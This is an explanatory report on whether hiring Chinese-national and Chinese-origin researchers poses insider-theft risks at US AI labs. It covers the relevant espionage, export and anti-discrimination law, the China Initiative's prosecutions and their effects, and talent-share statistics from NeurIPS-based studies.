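# Chinese-national and Chinese-origin researchers at US AI labs as a security question

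## Who the researchers are and what could leak

Many of the people who build advanced AI in the United States come from China. The US government sees China as its main rival in the field and the country most likely to try to steal American AI secrets. As a result, hiring these researchers has become a security question for Congress, federal agencies and AI companies.

A Chinese citizen who works on training methods at a frontier lab (a company that trains the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind) could copy files and sell them. A Chinese official could put pressure on them through their parents. They could also resign and do good work at a job in Beijing without breaking any law. A lab that never hires them avoids these risks but loses their work, which a competitor may get instead. Firing them later has the further drawback that they take what they have learned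 with them.

### Four groups under one label

People who argue about "Chinese researchers" often merge four groups:

- Chinese citizens on visas, such as the H-1B for skilled workers
- Chinese citizens with green cards, who are permanent residents of the United States
- naturalised Americans born in China
- Americans of Chinese descent, many of whom have never lived there

Researchers with Chinese citizenship are Chinese nationals, whether they hold a visa or a green card. The term "Chinese-origin" also covers those who have become US citizens. Studies usually infer Chinese origin from a first degree taken in China, so their counts mix US citizens with non-citizens and miss most Americans of Chinese descent.

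One person can also move between groups. Someone who comes to California for a doctorate at 22 may hold a visa for years, then a green card, then a US passport. Their legal status changes at each step, but they may still know the same things about a lab's methods and have the same family in China.

Several federal rules affect these researchers. Statutes punish trade-secret theft, and the deemed-export rule restricts sharing certain technology with foreign nationals inside the United States. Two other laws protect workers from discrimination, one covering citizenship status and the other national origin.

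| Group | Theft statutes | Deemed-export rule | Protection from citizenship-status bias | Protection from national-origin bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese citizen on a visa | Apply | Applies | No | Yes |
| Chinese citizen with a green card | Apply | Does not apply | Yes, but it can lapse | Yes |
| Naturalised American born in China | Apply | Does not apply | Yes | Yes |
| American of Chinese descent | Apply | Does not apply | Yes | Yes |

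Some burdens apply only to visa holders. An employer that petitions for an H-1B worker must make a certification about export licensing, according to Mondaq's *Guide to Complying with US Export Control and Immigration and Anti-Discrimination Laws*. In September 2025, President Trump signed a proclamation adding a $100,000 charge to H-1B petitions, HR Dive reported.

### What can leave a lab

Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who copies them can run it. They are stored in large files, so a company can keep them on a few guarded servers and monitor who accesses them. Code and documents are harder to contain because people need them for their daily work, and copies end up on laptops, shared drives and chat channels. Know-how is even harder to contain because researchers remember which techniques helped, which failed and how to clean the data. Algorithmic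 secrets are unpublished knowledge of how to build and train models, whether written down or remembered.

A single secret can exist in several of these forms at once. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a study for the research organisation RAND by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), gives the example of a training recipe that exists as code, as internal documentation and as its developers' knowledge. The lab has to guard all three because a thief needs only one of them.

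Some of the best ideas are small, which makes them harder to protect. Participants in the study's workshop thought that an idea like the transformer's attention mechanism, the design behind most modern language models, could leak through an overheard phone call or a conversation at a party. A lab can block a suspicious download but can't take back what someone understood in a meeting. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export-control office, took a similar view of laboratories in its *Deemed Export FAQs*, which date from before 2013 and describe working side by side as the most effective way to disclose sensitive design know-how.

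Weights and know-how also benefit whoever gets them in different ways. A stolen weight file provides a working model at once, while a stolen training method is not usable on the first day but can be applied to every model its new owner trains afterwards. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. A rival that learned this technique before publication could have used it to make all its own models much more useful.

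That advantage is temporary and depends on having the computing power, data and engineers to use the method. From 2012 to 2023, the computing power needed for a language model to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months as methods improved. Progress at that rate makes a new method valuable, but it also means that rivals may soon find the same method or a better one themselves. How long a secret stays valuable varies from weeks to years.

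The obvious defence is to share each piece of information with fewer people. But the AI policy researcher Brundage explains in *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer* that when a company divides up knowledge of its models and algorithms, fewer people look at each research problem, and progress may slow. The same would be true at a lab with no foreign employees.

### Theft, pressure and changing jobs

Deliberate theft for gain is the simplest case. An insider, meaning someone with authorised access, copies material to sell it, start a company or impress a new employer. People of every nationality have these motives. *Protecting Trade Secrets in the AI Sector*, by Counihan, Damm and Solowiejczyk, describes several recent disputes in which AI companies alleged that staff took model-related secrets in their last days on the job and went straight to a competitor.

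An insider who cooperates under pressure may not want to help. A foreign government can threaten a relative, a business interest or the person's own safety on a visit home. Ties to China matter most in these cases, and this is the strongest reason for treating Chinese nationals as a special case. But citizenship is only a rough guide to those ties. A naturalised American with parents in Shanghai may be easier to coerce than a Chinese citizen whose whole family has moved to California, and an American of Chinese descent may have nobody in China to threaten.

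Even when a researcher changes jobs lawfully, taking no files and betraying no confidence, the new employer gains their years of experience. Some of that experience is general skill, which people expect to take from job to job, but some may be a specific secret that belongs to the old employer, and in machine learning the two can be very hard to tell apart. For example, a researcher who knows that an approach failed will avoid it at the next company without telling anybody why.

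People often leak secrets without deciding to help anyone. The experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted were most concerned about human intelligence threats, which include bribery, extortion, planted job candidates, former employees and coaxing secrets out of people in conversation. The study stresses that staff can give information away by accident, in casual talk or at conferences. Its ratings are 20 specialists' judgments of what is feasible, not a count of incidents, so they can't show how often any of this happens or whether Chinese nationals are involved more often than others.

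### Two crimes with different thresholds

Federal law has had two crimes for stolen trade secrets since 1996. For trade secret theft (18 U.S.C. § 1832), prosecutors must prove that the defendant meant the secret to economically benefit someone other than its owner, and intended or knew that this would injure the owner. The maximum sentence is 10 years in prison per count.

Economic espionage (18 U.S.C. § 1831) carries up to 15 years in prison per count. The U.S. Code's *Economic espionage* section requires prosecutors to prove, as an extra element, that the defendant intended or knew that the offence would benefit a foreign government, instrumentality or agent. The benefit need not be economic. The comment on the Ninth Circuit's *23.14 Economic Espionage (18 U.S.C. § 1831)*, the model jury instruction for federal courts in California and other western states, refers to "any manner of benefit".

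A company counts as a "foreign instrumentality" if a foreign government substantially owns, controls, sponsors or dominates it. So an engineer who takes files to a private start-up in Shenzhen may be guilty only of trade secret theft. If the engineer knows that the start-up is substantially state-sponsored, or intends the work to help the Chinese government, the charge can become economic espionage. In January 2026 a jury convicted the former Google engineer Linwei Ding of both crimes, according to the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*.

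Both statutes apply to "whoever" commits the act, regardless of nationality. An American who sells a lab's secrets to Beijing can be guilty of economic espionage, while a Chinese national who sells them to a competitor in Seattle, with no foreign government involved, can be guilty only of theft.

Both statutes forbid communicating or conveying a secret, as well as copying or downloading it, so they could cover a secret passed on from memory. That is harder to prove than a download, because a conversation usually leaves no log. Neither statute makes it a crime to work for a Chinese company.

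### Sharing technology as an export

Export law can apply even when nobody steals anything. When a US employer releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person on its American staff, the law treats this as an export to that person's country, known as a "deemed export". Showing the technology to a colleague or discussing it with them can count as release, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidelines for Preparing Export License Applications Involving Foreign Persons (Deemed Exports/Reexports)* (2024). The employer needs a licence if it would need one to send the same technology to the colleague's country.

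The term "foreign person" excludes US citizens, green-card holders and protected people such as refugees. A Chinese citizen with a green card can therefore receive controlled technology on the same terms as a US-born citizen, while a British colleague on a visa is a foreign person. The June 2026 order that temporarily barred foreign persons from two Anthropic models used the same category, so it covered many people who were not Chinese nationals and did not cover Chinese nationals with green cards.

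US rules differ on how to treat people who have changed citizenship. The Commerce Department looks at a foreign person's most recent citizenship or permanent residency, so it treats a Chinese-born researcher who became Canadian and works in the United States on a visa as Canadian. Boston College's *Key Definitions* explains that the State Department's arms regulations, which cover defence technology, count every country where the person holds or has held citizenship. The State Department would therefore treat the same researcher as both Chinese and Canadian.

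The rule covers controlled technology, which excludes published work and fundamental research (the kind that scientists ordinarily publish). *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*, a 2026 article on the law and policy site Just Security, argues that a frontier model's output can count as controlled technology in some cases, for example during tests of what the model knows about weapons, but that most employees never need to touch such material. Among those who do, Chinese nationals without green cards have the most difficulty getting access. The Commerce Department has licence exceptions for nationals of partner countries but no comparable one for China, and the policy under the arms regulations is to deny licences for Chinese nationals. Employers in other industries manage these restrictions with technology control plans, which are written rules on who may access controlled technology.

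### What an employer may not do

A lab worried about leaks can't simply stop hiring people from China. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, as codified in the U.S. Code, forbids employers to refuse to hire, dismiss or otherwise disadvantage someone because of national origin. A worker only has to show that origin was a motivating factor, even if there were others. The law protects people regardless of birthplace, citizenship or immigration status, according to Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *EEOC Issues New Enforcement Guidance on National Origin Discrimination*, so all four groups can rely on it.

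Citizenship is not a protected category under Title VII. But an employer may not use a citizenship rule whose purpose and effect is to discriminate by national origin, according to *New EEOC Issuance on National Origin Discrimination* (2025). Refusing to hire Chinese citizens while accepting visa holders from all other countries would invite a claim of national origin discrimination.

A second law, the U.S. Code's *Unfair immigration-related employment practices* section (8 U.S.C. § 1324b), bars discrimination over citizenship status in hiring and firing. It protects citizens, green-card holders, refugees and people with asylum, but not visa holders. Green-card holders can lose this protection if they don't apply for naturalisation within six months of becoming eligible. An employer may always prefer a US citizen over an equally qualified non-citizen.

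Some employers have cited export controls to justify citizenship limits. The Justice Department's *How to Avoid Immigration-Related Discrimination when Complying with U.S. Export Control Laws* (2024) says that the export rules contain no hiring requirements and give employers no reason to reserve jobs for citizens. Under a settlement described in the National Law Review, General Motors had to stop requiring green-card holders to show foreign passports as a condition of employment.

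Both laws have national-security exceptions that depend on government requirements. Title VII lets an employer reject someone who has not met a security requirement that a federal statute or executive order places on the job or on access to the workplace. The citizenship law allows discrimination that a law, regulation, executive order or government contract requires. As the statutes are worded, a lab that excluded Chinese nationals purely on its own judgement could use neither exception. A federal order requiring the exclusion would put the lab in a much stronger position.

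## The China Initiative and its effect on scientists

The Justice Department ran the China Initiative, a large enforcement campaign against Chinese theft of American research, from November 2018 to February 2022. Most of the people it charged were of Chinese heritage, and few worked on AI. But it left the kind of court records and survey data that nobody yet has for AI labs. These give some idea of how often suspicion of Chinese-origin researchers led to a proven theft, and of how the much larger number of scientists who never faced charges responded.

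### What the programme was meant to stop

Jeff Sessions, then the attorney general, announced the China Initiative in a speech, *New Initiative to Combat Chinese Economic Espionage* (2018). He spoke mostly about theft, saying that hackers, or an employee walking out of the door, could take years of work in minutes. He said that the Justice Department had charged nobody with spying for China between 2013 and 2016, but three people since the start of 2017. The department was also prosecuting five cases of theft or attempted theft of trade secrets for the Chinese government's benefit.

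Sessions announced a new indictment along with the initiative. Prosecutors accused the Chinese state-owned company Fujian Jinhua, the Taiwanese company UMC and three people from Taiwan of stealing memory-chip secrets worth up to $8.75 billion from Micron, a manufacturer in Idaho. One of the three had run a firm that Micron bought, then left for UMC and allegedly organised the theft from there. So the case that introduced the China Initiative was about insiders, but none of the people charged came from mainland China. UMC pleaded guilty to trade secret theft in 2020, and a federal judge acquitted Fujian Jinhua in 2024.

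John Demers, the head of the department's National Security Division, led the programme with a senior FBI executive, five US attorneys and other officials. Their main job was to identify the most important trade-secret theft cases and make sure those cases had enough resources. But Sessions also told them to look at research labs and universities, which he described as new targets of Chinese espionage. That instruction later shaped the programme's reputation more than the Micron case did.

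### From stolen secrets to grant forms

A prosecutor who suspects a professor of passing technology to China has to identify a secret, its owner and an intent to benefit someone else. University research often involves no secret, because scientists plan to publish it, so it is much easier to build a case on grant paperwork.

People who apply for federal research money must list their other jobs, grants and commitments. The funding agency uses the list to check for conflicts of interest and to judge whether the applicant has time to do the work. A professor who leaves out a post at a Chinese university may have committed the crime of making a false statement. To convict, prosecutors must prove that the professor knew the statement was false and that it was "material", meaning capable of influencing the agency's decision. If the professor left out the post as part of a scheme to get money by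 deceit, prosecutors can also charge wire fraud, and neither charge requires them to show that anything secret went to China.

By 2020 about half of the programme's newly announced cases were of this kind. Bloomberg News analysed the 50 indictments on the programme's webpage in December 2021 and found that the largest group, 38%, accused academics of fraud for hiding relationships with Chinese institutions. About a fifth concerned sanctions or illegal exports, and about another fifth economic espionage. Prosecutors alleged in only three cases that secrets had reached Chinese agents.

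Andrew Lelling, a former US attorney in Boston, attributed the pattern to espionage cases taking longer to investigate. That is probably part of the explanation, since an agency already has a false form in its files, while a covert relationship may take years to uncover. But it also means that the easiest cases to bring were those least connected to what Sessions had announced.

The disclosure cases reflected a real worry. China's talent programmes offer money or posts to experts abroad, and an agency can't judge whether such an arrangement creates a conflict if it doesn't know about it. But joining one of these programmes is not itself a crime, and hiding it is not the same as handing over technology. Reporters at MIT Technology Review found 19 China Initiative cases involving scientists suspected of taking part in Thousand Talents, the best known of these programmes. In 14 of them, prosecutors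 accused the scientist of failing to disclose Chinese ties, but they did not allege a transfer of American intellectual property in any of those 14.

### Why the counts differ

The Justice Department never defined a China Initiative case or published an official total, so the magazine's reporters built their own database, published in December 2021. They found 77 cases. The department charged 148 people in all, according to *Criminalizing China to Criminalizing the Chinese* (Yu, 2024). Nearly 90% of the defendants in the magazine's database were of Chinese heritage. By December 2021, courts had convicted about a quarter of all defendants, and many of the rest were still awaiting an outcome. "Chinese heritage" here covers Chinese nationals, naturalised Americans and people with other passports, so the figure can't show how many defendants a citizenship rule would have caught.

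Emails and written answers that the Department of Justice later released show that its press office maintained the official list of cases from press releases, with guidance from the National Security Division on which cases to include. At one time a press assistant updated it every Friday, but by November 2021 it was months out of date.

On 9 November 2021 Marc Raimondi, a former department spokesman, emailed the press office after a call from a reporter at the magazine, who had asked why only 17 of the 75 cases on the page were for economic espionage. Raimondi had replied that the programme was never limited to that charge, and that any trade-secret case with a connection to China would count. The reporter had also asked about a turtle-smuggling case, which Raimondi was surprised to find on the list and recommended removing. He thought a case against an MIT professor belonged on the list,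 but it was missing.

Five days later the press office's deputy director, Wyn Hornbuckle, told staff to take down the turtle case, which had nothing to do with China, and several cases that had ended in dismissal or acquittal. He also told them to add the recent conviction of a Chinese intelligence officer. The original press releases stayed on the department's website with a note about the outcome. By the magazine's count, the revision removed 17 cases and 39 defendants and added two cases and five defendants.

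The Justice Department corrected a mistake when it removed the turtle-smuggling case from its list of China Initiative cases. But it also removed acquittals, which made the list less useful because anyone who calculated a success rate from it would overstate how often prosecutors had won in court.

Other counts use different cut-offs. *Watch Out for Unexplained Changes in the DOJ Online Report*, by APA Justice, a group that campaigns for Asian American scientists, records 71 prosecutions on the Justice Department's official page in June 2021. The Los Angeles Times' *Why Trump's anti-spy 'China Initiative' is unraveling* (2021) gives the department's figures for academics alone.

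| Who counted | When | Total | What they counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| APA Justice | June 2021 | 71 | Prosecutions on the department's page |
| Los Angeles Times | September 2021 | 12 | Prosecutions of people at academic institutions, with four convictions |
| Raimondi's email | November 2021 | 75 | Cases on the department's page before the revision |
| Bloomberg News | December 2021 | 50 | Indictments on the page after the revision |
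| MIT Technology Review | December 2021 | 77 | Cases in its own database, including some missing from the page |

### Three professors

Anming Hu, a Chinese-born Canadian citizen, was an engineering professor at the University of Tennessee in Knoxville. FBI agents watched him for 21 months and found no evidence of espionage. Prosecutors then charged him with three counts of fraud and three of making false statements. The law limits what NASA can fund jointly with China, and they argued that he had hidden his work for a Chinese university from the agency.

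At Hu's trial in June 2021, an FBI agent admitted making false statements during the investigation. It also came out that the university had given the FBI his records without a warrant. The jury couldn't agree on a verdict. The government wanted to retry him, but in September 2021 Judge Thomas Varlan acquitted him, ruling that "no rational jury" could conclude that he had intended to defraud NASA. The university had fired Hu in 2020 and took him back in 2022. He no longer accepts researchers or students from China, to avoid the risk.

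Gang Chen, a mechanical engineer at MIT and a naturalised American, was arrested in January 2021. Prosecutors charged him with wire fraud, lying to a federal agent and failing to report a foreign bank account. They said he had not properly disclosed his ties to China in applications for research grants. Much of the early publicity concerned $25 million from a university in Shenzhen. MIT's president replied that the contract was with MIT itself, and the institute paid for Chen's defence.

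More than 170 MIT professors signed a letter supporting Chen, according to Axios' *DOJ's China Initiative under scrutiny as cases fall apart* (2022), and the case caused a wave of public anger that earlier arrests had not. Prosecutors dropped the charges after 371 days, and a judge dismissed the case on 20 January 2022. The prosecutors admitted they could no longer meet their burden of proof, according to the law firm Dechert's *Department of Justice "China Initiative" Dead in Name, Alive in Substance* (2022). Chen has since switched to research topics with less obvious commercial uses and avoids contact with researchers and students from China.

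The third case, against Franklin Tao, a chemist at the University of Kansas, took almost five years. In August 2019 he became the first academic the department charged under the programme. Prosecutors said he had hidden a post at Fuzhou University in China while working on federal grants. The FBI's investigation had relied on false evidence from an informant.

In April 2022 a jury convicted Tao of three counts of wire fraud and one of making a false statement, and acquitted him of four other counts. The trial judge threw out the fraud convictions that September because prosecutors had not shown that Tao obtained money or property through the alleged deception. The remaining conviction was for a false statement on a conflict-of-interest form that Tao had given to his university. In July 2024 the federal appeals court for the Tenth Circuit reversed the remaining conviction by two votes to one.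 The majority found no evidence that the statement could have influenced a funding decision at either of the federal agencies involved.

Gorski and Toomey (2021), lawyers at the American Civil Liberties Union, used Tao's and Hu's cases as examples of prosecutors turning employment or administrative matters into crimes. They wrote before either case was over, and the later rulings mostly support their view. The rulings still leave universities and agencies reason to act on undisclosed foreign jobs. An employer can discipline someone for breaking a disclosure rule, and an agency can ask for its money back, without proving fraud beyond a reasonable doubt.

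### Prosecutions that succeeded

The department did better when it had evidence of a theft. Xiaorong You, a chemist, worked for two American companies that had access to valuable formulas for coating the inside of drinks cans without bisphenol-A. She stole the formulas while setting up a competing business in China, and she and her Chinese corporate partner received millions of dollars in Chinese government grants for the business, according to Crowell & Moring's *DOJ appointments at the top and recent enforcement actions* (2021). In April 2021 a jury convicted her of economic espionage and other crimes. An appeals court upheld the convictions in 2023 but ordered a new sentencing.

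You's case involved most of what the programme's founders worried about: an insider, a secret with commercial value, a Chinese competitor and money from the Chinese state. But she was a naturalised US citizen, so a ban on hiring Chinese nationals would not have kept her out of either company.

In November 2021 a jury convicted Xu Yanjun, an officer of China's Ministry of State Security, of trying to steal aviation trade secrets. Xu had cultivated a Chinese-born engineer at GE Aviation, first with an invitation to give a talk in China and then with requests for technical information. The case is good evidence that Chinese intelligence recruits through professional contacts and sees Chinese-origin staff as promising targets. It also shows that such staff can help stop theft, since the engineer helped the FBI catch Xu.

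Some disclosure cases also held up in court. Charles Lieber, a Harvard chemist with no Chinese heritage, had concealed his involvement in Thousand Talents, and a jury convicted him in December 2021 of making false statements to federal officials and filing false tax returns. He took a post in Shenzhen in 2025.

### The dispute about bias

Critics said the programme amounted to racial profiling, an accusation that predated it. In 2015 the government charged Xiaoxing Xi, a Chinese American physicist, with wire fraud, claiming that he had shared a sensitive technology called a "pocket heater". As Gorski and Toomey explain, the government's claim was wrong.

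Longer-term statistics come from prosecutions under the Economic Espionage Act, the 1996 law that created the two trade-secret crimes. *Prosecuting Chinese "Spies"*, a law review article, uses defendants' names to infer their ethnicity because court records rarely give race. People of Chinese descent made up 17% of those charged under the act from 1997 to 2009, and 52% after that. The article cautions that prosecutors may have treated defendants differently partly because of differences in what the defendants did. The increase in the share charged could reflect more theft for China's benefit, or investigators spending more time looking for it.

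Court outcomes suggest that prosecutors charged some Chinese-named defendants on thinner evidence. According to SCCEI's *Racial Profiling under the Economic Espionage Act*, a brief from a Stanford research centre on China's economy, Chinese-named defendants were 13.2% more likely than others to have their cases dismissed or to be acquitted. They were also found guilty on 26.8% fewer counts, although they faced harsher indictments. If prosecutors required equally strong evidence against everybody, both groups should win about equally often. The gap isn't conclusive, because a case with witnesses and documents in China may be harder to prove whoever the defendant is.

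The same brief finds no statistically significant difference between how prosecutors treated Chinese Americans and Chinese nationals. US citizenship, which matters a great deal in export law, therefore gave Chinese Americans little visible protection in these cases.

Matthew Olsen took over the National Security Division in November 2021 and soon began a review of the programme. He announced its end on 23 February 2022 in a speech, *Countering Nation-State Threats*. He said that grouping cases under the China label had "helped give rise to a harmful perception" that the department used a lower standard for conduct connected to China, or viewed people with ties to the country differently. He also worried that the department would lose the trust of communities the Chinese government targets, and that scientists would become afraid to work in the United States.

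Olsen said he believed that genuine security concerns had driven prosecutors' actions. The review, whose purpose he called "forward-looking", assessed whether the programme still suited the department's needs. It therefore did not settle whether prosecutors had been biased in the past.

Olsen changed how the department handled cases against academics. His division would supervise them and consider the evidence of intent and materiality, the connection to national or economic security, and whether a civil or administrative penalty was enough. Researchers who voluntarily corrected past omissions and resolved the matter with their funding agency would be less likely to face prosecution. Hu's case had already failed over intent, and a court would later overturn Tao's last conviction over materiality. But the department did not drop every pending case, and Tao went on trial weeks later.

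Defenders of the programme thought the attention to failed academic cases distracted people from the threat. FBI Director Christopher Wray called Chinese theft of technology "part of a coordinated campaign by the Chinese government" in a statement reproduced by the USC U.S.-China Institute. Wray told Congress in April 2021 that the FBI had about 2,000 open economic espionage cases that led back to the Chinese government, up 1,300% over a few years, the Los Angeles Times reported. The Department of Justice (2021) stated on its case page that about 80% of its economic espionage prosecutions involved alleged conduct that would benefit the Chinese state, and that around 60% of all trade secret theft cases had some connection to China.

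*From Outside Assaults to Insider Threats* (2025), by the Washington think tank ITIF, makes a similar case. It describes a single espionage system that includes cyber intrusions, theft by insiders and transfers disguised as collaboration. It also accepts that the movement of talent between countries is legitimate and can be beneficial.

The defenders are right that prosecutions understate the problem. Counterintelligence cases can end without a public charge because the suspect is abroad or because a trial would expose sources. But an open investigation only means that agents suspect something, and the number of investigations rises when the FBI assigns more people to look. The 80% figure describes who stood to gain from alleged espionage, which is a reason to take the Chinese government seriously as an adversary. An employer can't use it to estimate what share of Chinese-origin researchers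 would steal anything, because it leaves out everyone who never came under suspicion.

### Fear and departures

The department charged about 150 people, but many thousands of other scientists followed the cases. *Caught in the crossfire* (Xie, Lin and colleagues, 2023) is the best-known study of how they reacted. It uses publication records to track where scientists went and a survey to learn how they felt.

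In the first part of *Caught in the Crossfire*, the researchers looked for people with Chinese surnames who had first published from a US institution and later gave an address abroad. The 2022 preprint refers to more than 2.3 million papers and the published version to more than 200 million. The larger number matches the size of the whole Microsoft Academic Graph, the database they drew on.

A study summarised in SCCEI's *Reverse Brain Drain* found 19,955 Chinese-origin scientists who left the United States between 2010 and 2021. According to the summary, annual departures rose from 900 to 2,621 over that period, and went up by 75% after the China Initiative began in 2018. The share moving to mainland China or Hong Kong rose from 48% to 67%. Life scientists left in the largest numbers, and more than 1,000 of them left in 2021.

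Departures were already rising before 2018. If the 75% increase is from 2018 to 2021, about 1,500 scientists left in 2018, and departures grew roughly 6 or 7% a year before the China Initiative and about 20% a year afterwards. Something seems to have changed around 2018, but these figures aren't enough to establish that the initiative was the cause.

China was becoming more attractive over the same years, as it invested heavily in science and its universities could offer high pay, prestige and capable assistants. That can't explain the whole rise in departures, because the number of Chinese-origin scientists leaving for other countries also rose, from about 470 in 2010 to about 865 in 2021. The number working in the United States may also have grown, in which case more would leave even if each one was no more likely to go.

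The pandemic makes the last two years especially hard to interpret, because it closed labs, restricted travel and came with a wave of anti-Asian hostility. Publication records also show moves late, since a scientist's new address appears only in their next paper. Some scientists who seem to have left in 2021 may therefore have left earlier.

The method also can't distinguish Chinese nationals from Americans of Chinese descent, because it identifies people by surname. It misses researchers who left for companies and stopped publishing, which matters for AI because many researchers in the field work in industry.

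For the survey, Xie and colleagues questioned 1,304 scientists of Chinese descent with tenured or tenure-track jobs at US universities, between December 2021 and March 2022. The main results were:

- 72% did not feel safe as academic researchers
- 42% were afraid to conduct research
- 65% worried about their collaborations with China
- 61% had considered leaving the United States
- 45% of those with federal grants now wanted to avoid applying for them
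- 89% wanted to contribute to US leadership in science and technology

When asked why they felt unsafe, 67% of respondents cited government investigations of Chinese-origin researchers and 65% cited anti-Asian hate and violence, so the fear can't all be attributed to the Justice Department. Of the 445 people who intended to avoid federal grants, 84% feared legal liability for mistakes on forms. Such mistakes were the basis of many of the disclosure cases. Faculty in engineering and computer science were among those most likely to fear doing research and to avoid grants.

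Frightened or angry people may have been more willing to answer the survey, which would inflate its figures. It also took place while Chen's case was collapsing and Olsen was ending the programme, so the subject was in the news. There is no matching survey from before 2018. A separate 2021 survey did have a comparison group. In it, 50.7% of Chinese scientists reported considerable fear of US government surveillance, against 11.7% of non-Chinese scientists. Self-selection could produce that gap only if it affected the two groups differently.

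Considering a move is also much easier than making one. About 5,800 students from China earned US doctorates in science and engineering in 2020, and in earlier surveys about 87% of new China-born PhDs said they would stay. The 2,621 departures in 2021 are a serious loss next to those numbers, but most of the people the country had trained were staying.

### What economists found

Economists have tried to identify causes by using comparison groups. *Building a Wall Around Science* (Flynn, Glennon and colleagues, 2024) compares ethnically Chinese students and scientists with others before and after 2016, when US-China relations began to worsen. If only the ethnically Chinese group's careers changed, a general cause such as a weak academic job market is a poor explanation.

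Between 2016 and 2019, ethnically Chinese students became 15% less likely to attend a US doctoral programme. Those who came became 4% less likely to stay after graduating. Both groups became more likely to go to another English-speaking country, so those the US lost did not necessarily go to China. The results also hold for ethnically Chinese students who were not from China, which suggests that hostility to Chinese people was part of the cause.

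The output of established, ethnically Chinese researchers in the United States fell by 2–6% compared with similar colleagues, and the rate at which they stopped publishing rose by 7%. These are modest effects across a very large group. The main data on students end in 2019, so the pandemic can't have caused the fall in applications and stays.

However, this study can't isolate the effect of the China Initiative. Flynn and colleagues date the start of the chilling effect to before the programme existed, and treat it as the combined result of political rhetoric, visa policy and investigations. This gives reason to doubt that ending one programme would undo the damage.

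Aghion, Antonin and colleagues (2025) studied how the China Initiative affected researchers in China. The programme complicated joint research with Americans and reduced its funding, so they compared researchers in China who had worked with Americans with others who had worked with Europeans. The first group's yearly citations fell by an estimated 6%, and the quality of their publications and co-authors declined. The effect was larger for highly productive researchers in fields that Americans dominated.

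Breaking up US–China collaborations affects American researchers as well as Chinese ones, though someone who mainly wants to slow China down could count it as a success. During the China Initiative, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), a major funder of US medical research, also investigated undisclosed foreign ties. According to *The impact of US–China tensions on US science*, US researchers who had previously collaborated with Chinese scientists published less in the life sciences after these investigations, and their work had less impact. The study included interviews with 12 scientists, about half of them of Chinese heritage. Most said their research had suffered, and two had lost access to NIH funding for several years. Nearly all had become reluctant to start or continue projects with Chinese institutions.

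None of these studies measures what happened at AI companies, where few researchers depend on federal grants and salaries are far higher than at universities. Evidence about whether AI researchers stay in the United States has to come from other sources.

### Attempts to bring it back

The Justice Department continued to prosecute theft for China's benefit after the programme ended. Two years later it charged the Google engineer Linwei Ding without any special initiative. Some Republicans in Congress wanted the programme back. On 11 September 2024 the House of Representatives voted 237–180 for a bill to create a successor inside the department, called the CCP Initiative after the Chinese Communist Party, but the bill did not become law.

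In 2025 a House committee also tried to revive the China Initiative, through language accompanying a spending bill. Lawmakers dropped the language in January 2026. The idea came up again at a congressional hearing in June 2026.

Investigations of Chinese researchers have increased without a formal revival of the China Initiative. Robert Fisher, a former federal prosecutor, calls the period since January 2025 "China Initiative 2.0". Federal agents have searched homes and stopped researchers at the border, and the government has revoked visas. Clay Zhu, a lawyer in California, sees a shift from criminal prosecution towards civil action, which attracts less attention.

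Most of the new criminal cases made public involve biological samples and undisclosed affiliations. Youhuang Xiang, a researcher at Indiana University, spent four months in detention after the FBI accused him of smuggling *E. coli* samples and hiding his Communist Party membership. He made a plea deal in April 2026, and a court ordered his deportation to China. His colleagues say he obtained the samples in a routine way.

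Departures have continued under the second Trump administration, according to Times Higher Education's *Top scientists lead growing exodus of Chinese academics from US*. One interviewee thought that losing future students might eventually matter more than losing established professors. If fewer top Chinese students come for doctorates, fewer will be available for research jobs several years later.

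## How many top US AI researchers come from China, and what losing them would cost

Of the top AI researchers working in the United States in 2022, 38% had taken their first degree in China, according to the Global AI Talent Tracker, a project that the Paulson Institute's think tank MacroPolo started in 2020. People usually cite this figure to show how much American AI research depends on people from China. It is reasonably solid, but people often use it for things it doesn't measure.

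### How the Talent Tracker works

MacroPolo counted researchers as top-tier if they had a paper accepted in 2019 at the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), one of the most selective conferences in AI, which accepted about 20% of submissions that year. It took a sample of 675 of these researchers and recorded where each had done a first degree, where they had gone to graduate school and where they worked at the time. *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025) describes this method and calls the first degree "a rough proxy for country of origin". Sheehan helped write the original study.

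The proxy is convenient because researchers list their degrees online and rarely list their citizenship. But it groups some US citizens with Chinese nationals, and it counts some Chinese nationals as American, such as those who came to places like Berkeley as undergraduates.

MacroPolo repeated the exercise with NeurIPS 2022 and closed in 2025. Its former managing director, Damien Ma, and Binyi Yang published a third edition, *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?*, with the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace in September 2026. They traced more than 10,000 of NeurIPS 2025's 25,677 authors. Their data came from OpenReview, the site where researchers submit NeurIPS papers and enter their own career histories, according to *China overtakes the US in elite AI talent, Carnegie China finds* (Stan, 2026).

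A sample of 10,000 has far less random error than one of 675. But the larger sample covers only people with full career histories, so the shares will be somewhat wrong if researchers in one country fill in their profiles more thoroughly than those elsewhere. More than 25,000 people at a single conference is also a large group to call "elite".

### Results from 2019 to 2025

| Share of the sample | 2019 | 2022 | 2025 |
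|---|---|---|---|
| First degree from China | 29% | 47% | 57% |
| First degree from the US | 20% | 18% | 13% |
| Working at US institutions | 59% | 42% | 34% |
| Working at Chinese institutions | 11% | 28% | 41% |

These are shares of everyone in the sample, wherever they work. The 38% figure covers only researchers at US institutions. In 2019, 27% of that group had a first degree from China and 31% had one from the United States. By 2022 the shares were 38% and 37%. WRAL TechWire's *In One Key Artificial Intelligence Metric, China Pulls Ahead of the U.S*, a reprint of a 2024 New York Times article, gives the same figures.

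The 38% is the share of top researchers at American institutions who come from China. It is easy to confuse with the 47% in the table, which is the share of the world's top AI researchers in 2022 who had started out at Chinese universities. Most of that 47% weren't in the United States.

The one-point lead over US-educated researchers means very little. If the 2022 sample was about as big as the 2019 one, it included a few hundred people at US institutions, and the margin of error on each share would be around five or six points. The rise from 27% to 38% is less likely to be due to chance.

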